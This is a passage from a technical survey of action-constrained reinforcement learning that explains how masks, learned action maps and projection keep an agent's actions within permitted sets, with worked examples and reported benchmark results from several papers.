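Alpha-projection is an older method that moves only forbidden actions. Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning*, developed it for airport security, where each action assigns a passenger to teams of screening equipment and a hard limit on risk gives a set of linear inequalities. The executed action is

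$$a'=\alpha a+(1-\alpha)c,$$

with the largest $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that makes $a'$ permitted. If the proposal breaks the inequality $m\cdot a\le b$, then

$$\alpha\le\frac{b-m\cdot c}{m\cdot a-m\cdot c}.$$

The example breaks $a_1+a_2\le 1$, so $\alpha=1/1.2\approx0.83$ and the executed action is (0.67, 0.33). Shah and colleagues argue that the executed action need not be the permitted action nearest to the proposal, because training adjusts the network until its proposals lead to good actions.

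Alpha-projection is not one-to-one, since the proposal (1, 0.5) lies on the same ray and also maps to (0.67, 0.33). The deterministic policy gradient passes through the map by the chain rule. For a forbidden proposal, it vanishes along the ray but not across it, so the network can still learn to turn towards a better action. SAC needs modification because the map concentrates probability on the edge of the set, where the density becomes infinite. Kasaura and colleagues use one density for the interior and another for the edge, and add the two entropies with a relative weight that they acknowledge is arbitrary.

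The centre has to lie strictly inside the set. If it were on a side, every proposal beyond that side would end at the centre, and the gradient there would be zero. Shah and colleagues use the Chebyshev centre, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the polytope, which a linear program can find. Their polytope never changed, so they computed the centre once. A set that depends on the state needs a new centre in each state, and Kasaura and colleagues save time by keeping the computed centres in the replay buffer.

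In simulations of airport screening, Shah and colleagues cut the average delay compared with earlier planning methods at the same level of risk. This is weak evidence for alpha-projection, because the learned policy could react to each arrival, while the earlier methods fixed one plan for each time window. The learned policy would have had that advantage with any method of enforcing the risk limit.

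Kasaura and colleagues introduced a smooth relative of alpha-projection called radial squashing. If the ray leaves the permitted set at the point $b$, then

$$a'=c+\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lVert a-c\rVert}{\lVert b-c\rVert}\right)(b-c).$$

The proposal in the example lies 1.2 times as far out as the edge. Since tanh(1.2) is about 0.83, the executed action is (0.56, 0.28). The map takes raw network outputs of any size one-to-one onto the interior of the set, so the executed action never quite reaches the edge. The map's gradient never vanishes, so SAC can compute the density in the usual way, but far outside the set the gradient along the ray becomes weak. At three times the distance to the edge, it is only 1% of its value at the centre. Most of the computation in both maps goes into finding the centre and the edge, and in the benchmark of Kasaura and colleagues both took much less time than projection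 layers built into the network.

The table adds a second proposal, (0.4, 0.2), which is already permitted, and the nearest permitted point for comparison.

| Map | (0.8, 0.4) becomes | (0.4, 0.2) becomes | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray mask | (0.53, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.13) | Yes |
| Alpha-projection | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.4, 0.2) | No |
| Radial squashing | (0.56, 0.28) | (0.36, 0.18) | Yes |
| Nearest point | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.2) | No |

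With the centre at zero, scaling the action along the ray keeps the ratio between its two components at 2 to 1, while moving it to the nearest permitted point changes the ratio to 7 to 3.

### Choosing in other coordinates

With the generator mask, the policy doesn't propose an action at all. It outputs one number $z_i$ between −1 and 1 for each generator, and the executed action is

$$a'=c+Gz.$$

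The diamond is centred at zero and has generators (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so outputs of 0.8 and 0.4 give the action (0.6, 0.2). The mask is one-to-one here because $G$ is square and invertible, but it is not one-to-one when there are more generators than action dimensions. For example, Stolz and colleagues used three directions, (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), for the drone with two rotors. If all three generators have their original length, the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both shift the thrusts by (1, 0).

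For a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the gradient with respect to the mean is

$$\nabla_\mu\log\pi'(a'|s)=G^{\top}\big(G\Sigma G^{\top}\big)^{-1}(a'-c-G\mu).$$

If $G$ is invertible, this reduces to the usual formula. The derivation uses an unbounded Gaussian, so some samples would fall outside the permitted set. The limit is hard only if the software also keeps every output between −1 and 1, for example by clipping. The gradient formula doesn't account for that step.

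Applying the mask takes only one matrix multiplication per action. However, the network needs one output per generator, and the number of generators has to be the same in every state. A round set needs many generators for a close fit. Stolz and colleagues used 36 for the walker's six joints. Nearly all 36 outputs have to be at −1 or 1 for an action to reach the edge of such a set.

The policy can also choose the components one at a time. In the diamond, $a_1$ can be anything from −1 to 1, and $a_2$ must then lie between $-(1-|a_1|)$ and $1-|a_1|$. Each output is rescaled to its component's interval, so the resulting action is always permitted. The action depends on the order, however. Outputs of 0.8 and 0.4 give (0.8, 0.08) if $a_1$ comes first and (0.48, 0.4) if $a_2$ does. The order also affects exploration. If an untrained policy picks $a_1$ first, evenly from its interval, half of its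 actions have $|a_1|>0.5$, although only a quarter of the diamond lies there. *Autoregressive Policy Optimization for Constrained Allocation Tasks* (2024) applies this approach to dividing up resources.

### Cutting off the distribution

The distributional mask of Stolz and colleagues extends the truncated Gaussian of the previous section to several dimensions. Its density is zero outside the permitted set, and inside the set it is

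$$\pi'(a|s)=\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\int_{A(s)}\pi(\tilde a|s)\,d\tilde a}\quad\text{for } a\in A(s).$$

The learner always receives the action it sampled. The method does not map one action to another, so the question of whether such a map is one-to-one does not arise.

Sampling takes the most computation. The software uses a random walk inside the permitted set. At each step it picks a random direction, computes the policy's density along a line in that direction, and draws a new point on the line. Stolz and colleagues take $N^3$ steps for an action with $N$ dimensions, or 8 steps for two rotors and 216 for six joints.

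The gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi'_\theta(a|s)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)-\nabla_\theta\log\int_{A(s)}\pi_\theta(\tilde a|s)\,d\tilde a.$$

In 2024, Stolz and colleagues left out the second term of the gradient because they could not compute it for zonotopes. Omitting it can move the mean in the opposite direction. In one dimension, suppose the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the permitted actions run from −1 to 0.5. The average sampled action is then 0.24. If an action of 0.4 does better than average, the full gradient raises the mean because 0.4 is above 0.24, but the shortened gradient lowers it because 0.4 is below 1.

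In a 2025 follow-up, Stolz and colleagues concluded that the omission severely degrades performance and proposed an estimate of the integral. They compute the integral exactly over the largest box inside the permitted set and the smallest box around it, then average the two results, giving the outer box a weight of $1/2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. For the diamond and a Gaussian centred at zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the inner box gives 0.47 and the outer one 0.91, so the estimate is 0.58, compared with a true value of 0.71. Even this rough estimate supplies a gradient that the earlier method lacked, and they report significantly better performance on three benchmarks. The method can also handle sets in separate pieces by covering them with boxes, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension.

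The simplest way to sample from a truncated distribution is to draw from the ordinary policy until a permitted action comes up. If 8% of draws are permitted, this takes 12.5 draws on average, and in about 1.5% of cases the first 50 draws all fail. No fixed number of draws guarantees success, which is a problem for a controller with a deadline. The 2025 method therefore switches to the random walk after a set number of failed draws.

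In *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) instead train the policy to propose fewer forbidden actions. Whenever the software rejects a draw, it does not execute the action but stores an imaginary transition in which the state stays the same and the learner receives a penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, staying in place brings no advantage, so the best permitted policy remains the best policy. The critic also learns a value for forbidden actions, so SAC can train the ordinary policy without the integral. To avoid tuning the penalty, Hung and colleagues train one network for all relative weights of reward and penalty.

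The tests covered eight tasks with five random seeds. After training, the share of draws that were permitted ranged from 72% in a bike-sharing task to almost 100% for the four-legged Ant robot. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a million evaluation steps took 57 seconds, compared with 180 to 254 seconds for four other methods. During training, the method mostly needed 100 to 100,000 times fewer calls to an optimisation solver. However, all methods in the tests used projection as a backstop, so the hard limit did not depend on rejection alone.

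### How the masks performed

Stolz and colleagues compared their three masks against PPO without a mask and PPO with random replacement. They tuned the settings of each method separately and trained it with ten random seeds per task. The table gives the average return of the trained policies. The quadrotor returns must be on a shifted scale, because the reward formula as printed can't give negative values.

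| | Navigation | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions permitted | 70% | 28% | 25% | about 8% |
| PPO without a mask | −71 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 19 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −14 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

All the masks beat plain PPO on every task where they ran. The Walker2D comparison puts plain PPO at a severe disadvantage, because an episode ended as soon as an action exceeded the power cap. More than 92% of random actions exceed it, so the unmasked policy had little chance to learn to walk. The policy trained without the cap scored 2,178, with only 0.05% of its actions within the cap. Its lead over the ray mask is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about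 1,000 for both.

The comparison with random replacement is a better test of the masks, because replacement also executes only permitted actions. In both quadrotor tasks, it did about as well as the masks. In the navigation task, it often reached the goal during training, when its choices were partly random, but not in any of the ten test runs shown in the paper. On Walker2D, its return was about an eighth of the ray mask's. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masks have the advantage when the permitted share is not too small. But the masks' advantage was largest on Walker2D, where the permitted share is smallest, so something else must matter too.

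Each of the 3D quadrotor's four generators points along one action axis, so its permitted sets are boxes that separate intervals could describe, and the task doesn't really test coupled limits. The evidence for coupled sets comes from the other three tasks, where the best mask varies. The generator mask did best in the navigation task, and the ray mask did best on Walker2D. Stolz and colleagues attribute the generator mask's lower score on Walker2D to its 36 outputs. In early trials with 12 generators, which gave a smaller permitted set, it did better than the ray mask.

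Training on Walker2D took 1.6 times as long as plain PPO with the generator mask, 2.7 times with the ray mask and about 170 times with the distributional mask. The distributional mask took about 60 hours, compared with 21 minutes for plain PPO. The power cap never changes, so these figures mostly reflect the time taken by the masks themselves. In the navigation task, the software also had to compute a new permitted set in every state, and training took about 16, 19 and 36 times as long as plain PPO. These multiples look large because plain PPO took less than three minutes. In the quadrotor tasks, training took between 2.4 and 6.3 times as long.

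### Maps that a network learns

All of the ray-based maps need a convex set, or at least one whose every point is visible from the centre. Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, need only a program that checks whether an action is permitted. They first train a network, the feasibility policy, to turn a state and a random point $z$ into a permitted action. Its target is the distribution

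$$p(a|s)=\frac{g(s,a)}{\int g(s,\tilde a)\,d\tilde a},$$

where $g$ is 1 for permitted actions and 0 for all others. The network generates a batch of actions, the program checks slightly perturbed copies of them, and an update moves the network's output closer to an even spread over the permitted set. This stage doesn't use rewards or run the task. An ordinary PPO or SAC policy then learns which $z$ to choose, and the replay buffer stores $z$ instead of the action. The gradient therefore needs no derivative of the learned map, which also need not be one-to-one.

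Theile and colleagues state that the network still generates some forbidden actions and does not strictly guarantee safety. Training cannot fully remove these actions when the permitted set is in two separate pieces, because the map is continuous and must also cover the gap between them. In their path-planning task, the trained network produced few forbidden actions. It also placed routes to the left and right of an obstacle close together in $z$, so a policy with a single Gaussian could explore both sides.

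On a simulated robot arm with seven joints and up to 20 obstacles, action mapping scored slightly higher than projection and broke the limits less often. Three agents were trained per method. Replacing any remaining forbidden action with standing still eliminated the violations and improved performance further. This works because the simulated arm has no inertia and can always stop. In the path-planning task, the aircraft flies at constant speed and can't stop, and the check was only approximate. Action mapping still clearly outperformed projection there, but it did not eliminate violations.

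Normalizing flows are a more structured kind of learned map. A flow is a chain of invertible steps. In Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2024), in *FlowPG*, each step leaves some coordinates $z_1$ unchanged and computes the others as

$$x_2=\big(z_2-t(z_1,s)\big)\,e^{-k(z_1,s)},$$

where $t$ and $k$ are neural networks. The flow is one-to-one by construction, and the policy gradient passes through it by the chain rule. Training it takes a large sample of permitted actions, which can be hard to collect. For a two-joint arm with the limit $a_1^2+a_2^2\le0.05$, only 3.9% of random actions qualify, so the researchers used specialised sampling methods.

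The trained flow turned 99.98% of random points into permitted actions for this arm, but only 86% for a bike-sharing task. On HalfCheetah, it could not produce 22% of the permitted actions, and the best action could be among those. Projection corrected any forbidden outputs. Training was still two to three times as fast as with NFWPO, an earlier method that repeatedly solves optimisation problems during its updates.

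A year later, Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for permitted samples. Their flow $f$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,z}\big[\lambda\,\mathrm{CV}(f(z,s),s)-\ln|\det J_f(z;s)|\big],$$

where CV measures by how much an action breaks the limits, $J_f$ is the matrix of the flow's derivatives and $\lambda$ is 1,000. The CV term pushes actions into the permitted set, and the other term spreads them out so that they don't all collapse onto one safe point. The researchers combined the flow with SAC and trained on $z$, which avoids the cost of passing gradients through the flow.

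An evaluation with ten seeds per task compared the new flow with FlowPG and three other methods, counting how often each produced a forbidden action before projection. With a non-convex limit on the two-joint arm, the new flow did so in 0.01% of training steps, FlowPG in 25% and the others in more than 95%. With a round permitted set on the same arm, FlowPG did better, at 0.03% against 1.7% for the new flow. The new flow's returns were similar to those of the best projection methods, and with non-convex limits its training ran about ten times as fast as that of methods that rely on a solver.

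The same comparison shows that a flow's accuracy on random points does not reliably predict its behavior in training. FlowPG's flow had been 97% accurate for HalfCheetah, yet 61% of its actions in training were forbidden. A likely reason is that a policy picks points with high estimated returns rather than random ones, and those may well be where the flow is wrong.

Projection gives these methods hard limits only if the permitted set is exact. In two spaceship tasks, Brahmanage and colleagues learned a linear model of how each action affects the distance to the walls. With projection onto the resulting set, they still reported violation rates of 12% and 11%. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (2024) derives each step of the flow from the constraint formulas instead of learning the map, which works only if the constraints are simple enough.

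## Masking discrete actions

When the actions form a list, the software can check every entry and remove the forbidden ones before the policy chooses. The permitted actions can lie anywhere in the list, so masking avoids the trouble that continuous maps have when the permitted set is in separate pieces. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection may not be possible for discrete actions, because there may be no sensible distance between them. In a game, for example, no move is obviously the nearest one to "open the door".

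### Removing actions before the softmax

A policy network has a fixed number of outputs, so it produces a score $z_a$ for every action on the list, permitted or not. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Masking first sets the scores of forbidden actions to minus infinity, which gives

$$\pi'(a|s)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{j\in A(s)}e^{z_j}} & a\in A(s)\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

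Action scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Masking the third action changes these probabilities to 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The first action is still 2.7 times as probable as the second, because masking scales both probabilities up by the same factor.

Programs usually set a forbidden action's score to a large negative number instead of minus infinity. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives −100 million as an example, and a computer rounds the exponential of that to zero. But if a state has no permitted actions, every score becomes −100 million, so the softmax gives all actions the same probability and the system executes a forbidden action without any error message.

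The stochastic policy gradient depends on how the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with each score:

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi'(a|s)}{\partial z_i}=\mathbf 1[i=a]-\pi'(i|s).$$

Both terms are zero if action $i$ is forbidden. If the policy takes the first action in the example and earns a return of 1, the update direction is (0.27, −0.27, 0), compared with (0.33, −0.24, −0.09) without the mask.

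Huang and Ontañón prove that this is a valid policy gradient. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable functions of the network's parameters. In a given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The formula therefore gives the gradient of the expected return of $\pi'$, the masked policy that selects the actions.

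An easy mistake is to apply the mask when sampling an action but not when computing the update. Suppose both permitted actions in the example lead to the same return $c$, so there is nothing to learn. The average update to the scores should be zero, but without the mask it is

$$c\,(\pi'-\pi)=c\,(0.07,\,0.02,\,-0.09).$$

If $c$ is positive, the more probable of the two permitted actions becomes even more probable for no reason. If $c$ is negative, the forbidden action's score rises, and no bad outcome ever lowers it because the policy never tries that action. Subtracting the average return, as actor-critic methods do, removes this drift only if the critic estimates the average correctly. PPO has a further problem because it compares each action's new probability with its probability at the time of sampling. If the software records 0.73 with the mask and later computes 0.67 without it, the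 action's probability seems to have fallen by 9% before any learning. The software therefore has to store each state's mask and use it in both calculations.

The same mistake occurs in language models trained by reinforcement learning, whose actions are tokens (words or parts of words). Their software often samples only from the most probable tokens, to improve the text rather than for safety. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), show that when the update ignores this limit, the model's output can become steadily more random or steadily less random. On a model with nine billion parameters, applying the mask in the update as well raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 8.8 percentage points after ten steps. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the same remedy, setting the excluded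 tokens' scores to minus infinity during training too. A designer can also choose the permitted tokens directly. The dialogue system in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) picks its strategy from a fixed set of labels, and the training software computes both old and new probabilities over that set. *VAM* (2026), a study of language models that play chess, instead imposes a penalty and ends the run when the model picks a move outside the mask. This becomes a hard limit only as the penalty approaches infinity.

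### Masks in Q-learning

DQN has no policy network, so the mask acts on the estimated values. The system executes the permitted action with the highest value, and random exploration also draws only from the permitted list. This is enough to keep the executed actions within the limit, but the learning target needs the mask too:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'\in A(s')}Q(s',a').$$

Consider a car that can choose speeds of 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 and is about to reach a state behind a lorry, where the limit is 18. In that state, the network estimates a value of 8 for driving at 18 and 11 for driving at the forbidden 24. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the target is 8.92 with the mask and 11.89 without it. The car never drives at 24 behind the lorry, so no experience corrects the estimate of 11. The error spreads to earlier states through their own targets, and the network comes to overvalue approaching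 lorries. Masking the target prevents this, but the replay buffer must then store the next state's mask or enough information to recompute it.

The usual convergence argument still works with the mask. If two tables of values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every entry, their highest permitted values also differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so each exact update shrinks the difference by the factor $\gamma$. With a finite table and enough exploration of the permitted actions, the values converge to those of the best permitted policy. Convergence is not guaranteed when a neural network replaces the table, with or without a mask.

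Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) note in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* that classical theory already allows action sets to vary with the state, but that graphics processors work best on a full table. Programmers therefore often keep the forbidden entries and multiply their rewards by zero. In the paper's model, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a forbidden action ends all further reward, so its value of zero is the lowest possible. If every reward were negative, however, a value of zero would make the forbidden actions look best. Setting their value to minus infinity works in both cases.

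### Masks against penalties

The traditional alternative to masking is to let the agent try forbidden actions and subtract a penalty from its reward each time. Huang and Ontañón compared the two approaches in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game, on a task where a worker harvests resources and carries them to a base. Each harvest and each delivery earns a reward of 1, and a return of 40 counts as solving the task. To act, the agent chooses the square of the unit it wants to command, an order and the order's details. Most combinations are invalid because the chosen square holds no unit that the player can command. A random choice of square is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map, but only 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

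They trained PPO for 500,000 steps with four random seeds per setting and tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The table gives the final average return, with the share of training needed to solve the task in brackets. A "naive mask" is applied when sampling actions but not when updating the policy.

| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Naive mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 (9%) | 40 (14%) | 59.6 (12%) | 33.5 |
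| 10×10 | 40 (11%) | 0.5 | 40 (14%) | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40 (11%) | 1 | 40 (31%) | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40 (18%) | 0.5 | 38.5 (49%) | 17.4 |

Penalties failed on the larger maps because the agents rarely found a reward. On the 10×10 map, penalized agents took between 1.6% and 3.4% of training to find their first reward, compared with 0.05% for masked agents. A large penalty made matters worse, and with a penalty of 1 on the smallest map, the agents learned to avoid invalid actions completely but collected nothing. The mask covered only the choice of unit and attack target, so masked agents could still give some invalid orders, and a complete mask might have done even better.

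Agents trained with naive masking also learned the task, and on the smallest map they even sent the worker to a second deposit on the far side. But they took much longer to learn on the large maps, and their policy changed far more from one update to the next than with any other method. Huang and Ontañón expect this to cause trouble in harder tasks.

*Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) gives another reason to use a mask. An agent may try to disconnect a power line that is already disconnected. If the software ignored such attempts, the learner would confuse them with deliberate decisions to wait, so the designers masked them.

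### Removing the mask after training

The mask may be missing when the trained policy is in use, for instance because it depends on information that a simulator provides but a real robot can't measure. Users can also leave it out by accident. Stable-Baselines3 Contrib, an add-on to a popular reinforcement learning library, includes a warning to test masked policies with its own evaluation functions instead of the standard ones.

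In µRTS, agents trained with masks and then run without them still collected some resources, and they did better than agents trained with penalties on all but the smallest map. But on the two largest maps, they chose an invalid unit in 150 to 165 of at most 200 steps. This is to be expected, because the score of a masked action receives no gradient. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training lowers the score of a permitted action that turns out badly but not that of a forbidden one, so a forbidden action can end up with the highest score.

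*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of PPO network with and without action masking in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Their average returns were between 30 and 46 with the mask and −0.9 without it.

### Valid action suppression

Training without a mask from the start causes a different problem, which Zabounidis and colleagues call valid action suppression. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor and descend a staircase at the far end. In the corridor, the action "descend" achieves nothing, so updates there lower its score. The network uses the same parameters in every state, so the score also falls at the staircase before the agent has reached it. When the agent does arrive, it rarely tries to descend.

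Their proof assumes that the score is $z_a(s)=\phi(s)\cdot w_a$, where $\phi(s)$ is a vector of features that all actions share and $w_a$ holds the parameters for one action. If the feature vectors of the corridor and the staircase have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8, a fall of 1 in the corridor lowers the score at the staircase by 0.8. Each softmax update raises some scores by as much as it lowers others, so the average score at the staircase stays constant. The sum of the exponentials therefore can't drop below its starting value. If all $n$ actions start with equal scores and the score of "descend" at the staircase $s^*$ has fallen by $K$ in total, then

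$$\pi(\text{descend}\,|\,s^*)\le\frac{e^{-K}}{n}.$$

With 43 actions the probability starts at 0.023, and a fall of 5.5 brings it below 0.0001.

In Craftax, the strongest of the three networks behaved much like this. Without a mask, its probability of descending at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million. With a mask, the probability remained between about 0.5 and 1. The final returns differed little (43.9 without the mask and 45.6 with it), and in a simpler version of the game the unmasked policy scored slightly higher (19.2 against 18.9). In these games, suppression mainly slows training, because the agent eventually visits enough staircases to recover.

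An entropy bonus does not prevent suppression. In the conference version of the paper, Zabounidis and colleagues explain that the bonus has no direct effect at a state the agent has never visited. It counteracts the fall in an action's probability only after the agent has reached that state, when the probability is already small.

A mask prevents suppression because it stops updates in the corridor from lowering the score of "descend". But it does not train the network to distinguish corridors from staircases, and Zabounidis and colleagues say this is why the policy collapses when the mask is missing. Their remedy, feasibility classification, adds outputs that predict which actions are permitted and trains them on the true mask, giving more weight to errors that would change the policy's behaviour more. With this method, the strongest network scored 43.2 in Craftax using its own predicted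 mask.

Such a mask is not a hard limit, since its predictions were only about 99% accurate. With the true mask still in place, the extra training raised that network's return from 45.6 to 48.8 but slightly lowered the returns of the other two, from 30.4 to 28.7 and from 38.3 to 38.1. Feasibility classification is therefore probably most useful as preparation for settings where the true mask is unavailable.

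### Masks that express human judgement

A mask can also exclude feasible actions that an expert considers unwise. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tests such masks with PPO on three planning problems.

Stappert and colleagues masked the actions of software that reorders cars in a car factory's paint shop. Cars of different colours arrive in random order, and the software stores them in a buffer with several lanes and retrieves them so that the colour changes less often. One mask removed impossible moves, such as taking a car from an empty lane. Others imposed rules, such as always retrieving a car of the current colour if one is at the exit of a lane. Two rules can together leave no action, because one may permit only retrieving a car and the other only storing one. The researchers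 therefore ranked the rules and applied a lower-ranked one only where no higher-ranked rule excluded any action. Compared with no mask, the full set of masks roughly halved the number of colour changes in a buffer of eight lanes for eight cars each, but made almost no difference in one of two lanes for two cars each.

In the second problem, a company may switch off its air conditioning up to three times a day, for 15 minutes each time, to keep its power consumption below 1.24 units. An untrained policy that switches it off half the time uses all three switch-offs in about an hour and a half, and the only reward comes at the end of the day. Without a mask, PPO failed on all 100 test days, even with perfect forecasts. With a mask that allowed switching off only when forecast consumption was at least 1.2, PPO succeeded on all 100 days with perfect forecasts and on 34 with the least accurate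 ones. Thresholds of 0.6 or less did not help.

The masks did harm in part of an inventory problem, where the policy decides how much stock to order. They relied on the standard rule of ordering enough to bring the stock, including orders on the way, up to a fixed level. Suppose this level is 18 and the company has 12 units in stock or on the way. The rule gives an order of 6, but orders come in multiples of 10. One mask permits any order within 10 units of the rule's amount, so the policy can order 0 or 10. The other permits only orders of at least that amount, so the policy can't put off ordering. The table gives the average cost per period, where holding one unit in stock costs 1.

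| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Close to the rule | At least the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
| 1 | Random | 3.27 | 3.56 | 3.79 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.33 | 5.06 | 5.16 |
| 4 | Random | 8.31 | 7.93 | 8.11 |

The standard rule approaches the optimum as lost sales become very expensive. When a lost sale cost only 1, the rule was a poor guide and the masks raised costs by up to 16%, but the masks lowered costs by up to 5% when a lost sale cost 4. Stappert and colleagues seem to have trained only one policy per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

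They also suggest that managers could add a new mask to a trained policy without retraining it. The success of masking in Grams's obstacle tests suggests that this should be much less risky than removing a mask.

### Very large action lists

Some computer games have too many possible actions for a network to practically output a score for each one. Dota 2 has 1,837,080, and Huang and Ontañón counted about three billion in µRTS on a 24×24 map. They therefore split each µRTS action into eight components, such as the unit, the type of order and the direction, and gave each component its own scores, which takes only 1,188 outputs. The probability of the whole action is the product of the component probabilities, and the software can mask each component separately.

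Separate masks are exact only if every permitted choice for one component is compatible with every permitted choice for the others. In µRTS, a worker can move but a base can't. If the masks permit both units and also permit the order "move", the policy can order the base to move. The policy can avoid such invalid orders by choosing the unit first, so that the software can compute the mask for the order based on that unit. The mask for the unit must also exclude any unit that has no valid order. This takes at most one check per output, or 1,188 checks instead of three billion.

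In games, checking whether an action is allowed is usually quick, such as testing whether the agent is standing on a staircase. In engineering design, the check can be very slow. Reboul and colleagues give the example of a building, where each action changes the design and only an extensive simulation can show whether the result meets the requirements. Because the whole mask can't be computed in advance, they study a learner that discovers it by trying actions.

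In Reboul and colleagues' model, each attempt reveals an exact score, and a positive score means the action is permitted. If the score is a linear function of $d$ known features, a learner that avoids every mistake it can predict from earlier scores makes at most $d$ mistakes, however many actions there are. They argue that penalties are a poor way to learn masks because penalties mix this exact information with noisy rewards.

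The timing of mistakes also matters, because a forbidden action ends the episode. In an episode of 100 steps that each earn up to 1, a failed test can lose up to 100 in reward on the first step but at most 1 on the last. One of their algorithms therefore plans ahead to test doubtful actions where failure would lose little reward. It still has to execute forbidden actions to learn the mask, which is acceptable if the result is a rejected design in a simulator but not if it is a damaged machine.

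## Projecting onto the nearest permitted action

With projection, the policy can propose any action, and the software corrects only forbidden proposals. If $\mu(s)$ is the proposed action, the executed action is the solution of

$$a^*=\arg\min_{a\in A(s)}\lVert a-\mu(s)\rVert^2.$$

For an interval this is clipping. In several dimensions the software usually has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

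A nearest action exists if the permitted set is not empty and includes its boundary. If the set is also convex, the nearest action is unique, because the point halfway between two equally near actions would also be permitted and would be nearer. Convexity also guarantees that projection never moves two proposals further apart. Both guarantees fail for a robot that must steer 10 to 30 degrees left or right to avoid an obstacle straight ahead. A proposal of 0 degrees has two nearest permitted actions, and moving the proposal from 1 degree left to 1 degree right changes the executed action by 20 degrees.

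The nearest action also depends on the units of each component, so the designer should choose them deliberately. Under the limit $a_1+a_2\le1$, the proposal (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.5). If the designer measures the first component in units half as large, the same change in it adds four times as much to the squared distance, and the result in the original units is (0.8, 0.2).

### A linear model of each safety signal

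Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, describe the permitted set through safety signals, such as the temperature in a data centre. Each signal $c_i$ has to stay at or below a limit $C_i$. They predict its next value with a model that is linear in the action:

$$c_i(s')\approx c_i(s)+g_i(s)\cdot a.$$

A small neural network computes the sensitivities $g_i(s)$ from the state. It learns them from recorded steps, whose actions can come from any policy or person.

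If at most one limit affects the solution, the projection needs no solver. For each signal, the software computes a multiplier

$$\lambda_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i\cdot\mu(s)+c_i(s)-C_i}{g_i\cdot g_i}\right),$$

and with the largest of them it executes $a^*=\mu(s)-\lambda_i g_i$. Suppose the proposed action is (1, 0.5), the sensitivity is (2, 1), the signal is now 0.2 and its limit is 1. The proposal would raise the signal to 2.7. The multiplier is $(2.5+0.2-1)/5=0.34$, so the executed action is (0.32, 0.16), which brings the signal to exactly 1.

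The formula can fail when two limits matter at once. If both components of the action must stay at or below 0.5 and the proposal is (1, 0.9), the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.4. The software applies only the larger multiplier and executes (0.5, 0.9), which breaks the limit on the second component. Dalal and colleagues report no trouble near corners in their tasks. For other systems, they suggest combining limits into one signal, such as the distance to the nearest wall, but they tried this only in their simplest task.

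The formula also ignores the motors' range. With a sensitivity of (0.2, 0.1), a signal of 1.3 and the same proposal, it returns (−1.2, −0.6). If the motors cannot go below −1, they execute (−1, −0.6) and the signal falls only to 1.04, although (−1, −1) would have met the limit.

Dalal and colleagues tested the correction with DDPG in four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a target along a line or inside a cube, and in the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target between walls. They trained the safety model for each task on data from 1,000 episodes of random actions. With the correction, none of the ten runs per task violated a constraint. When they instead penalized the agent for approaching the walls, many violations remained at all six penalty distances they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the version with the correction learned to reach the target.

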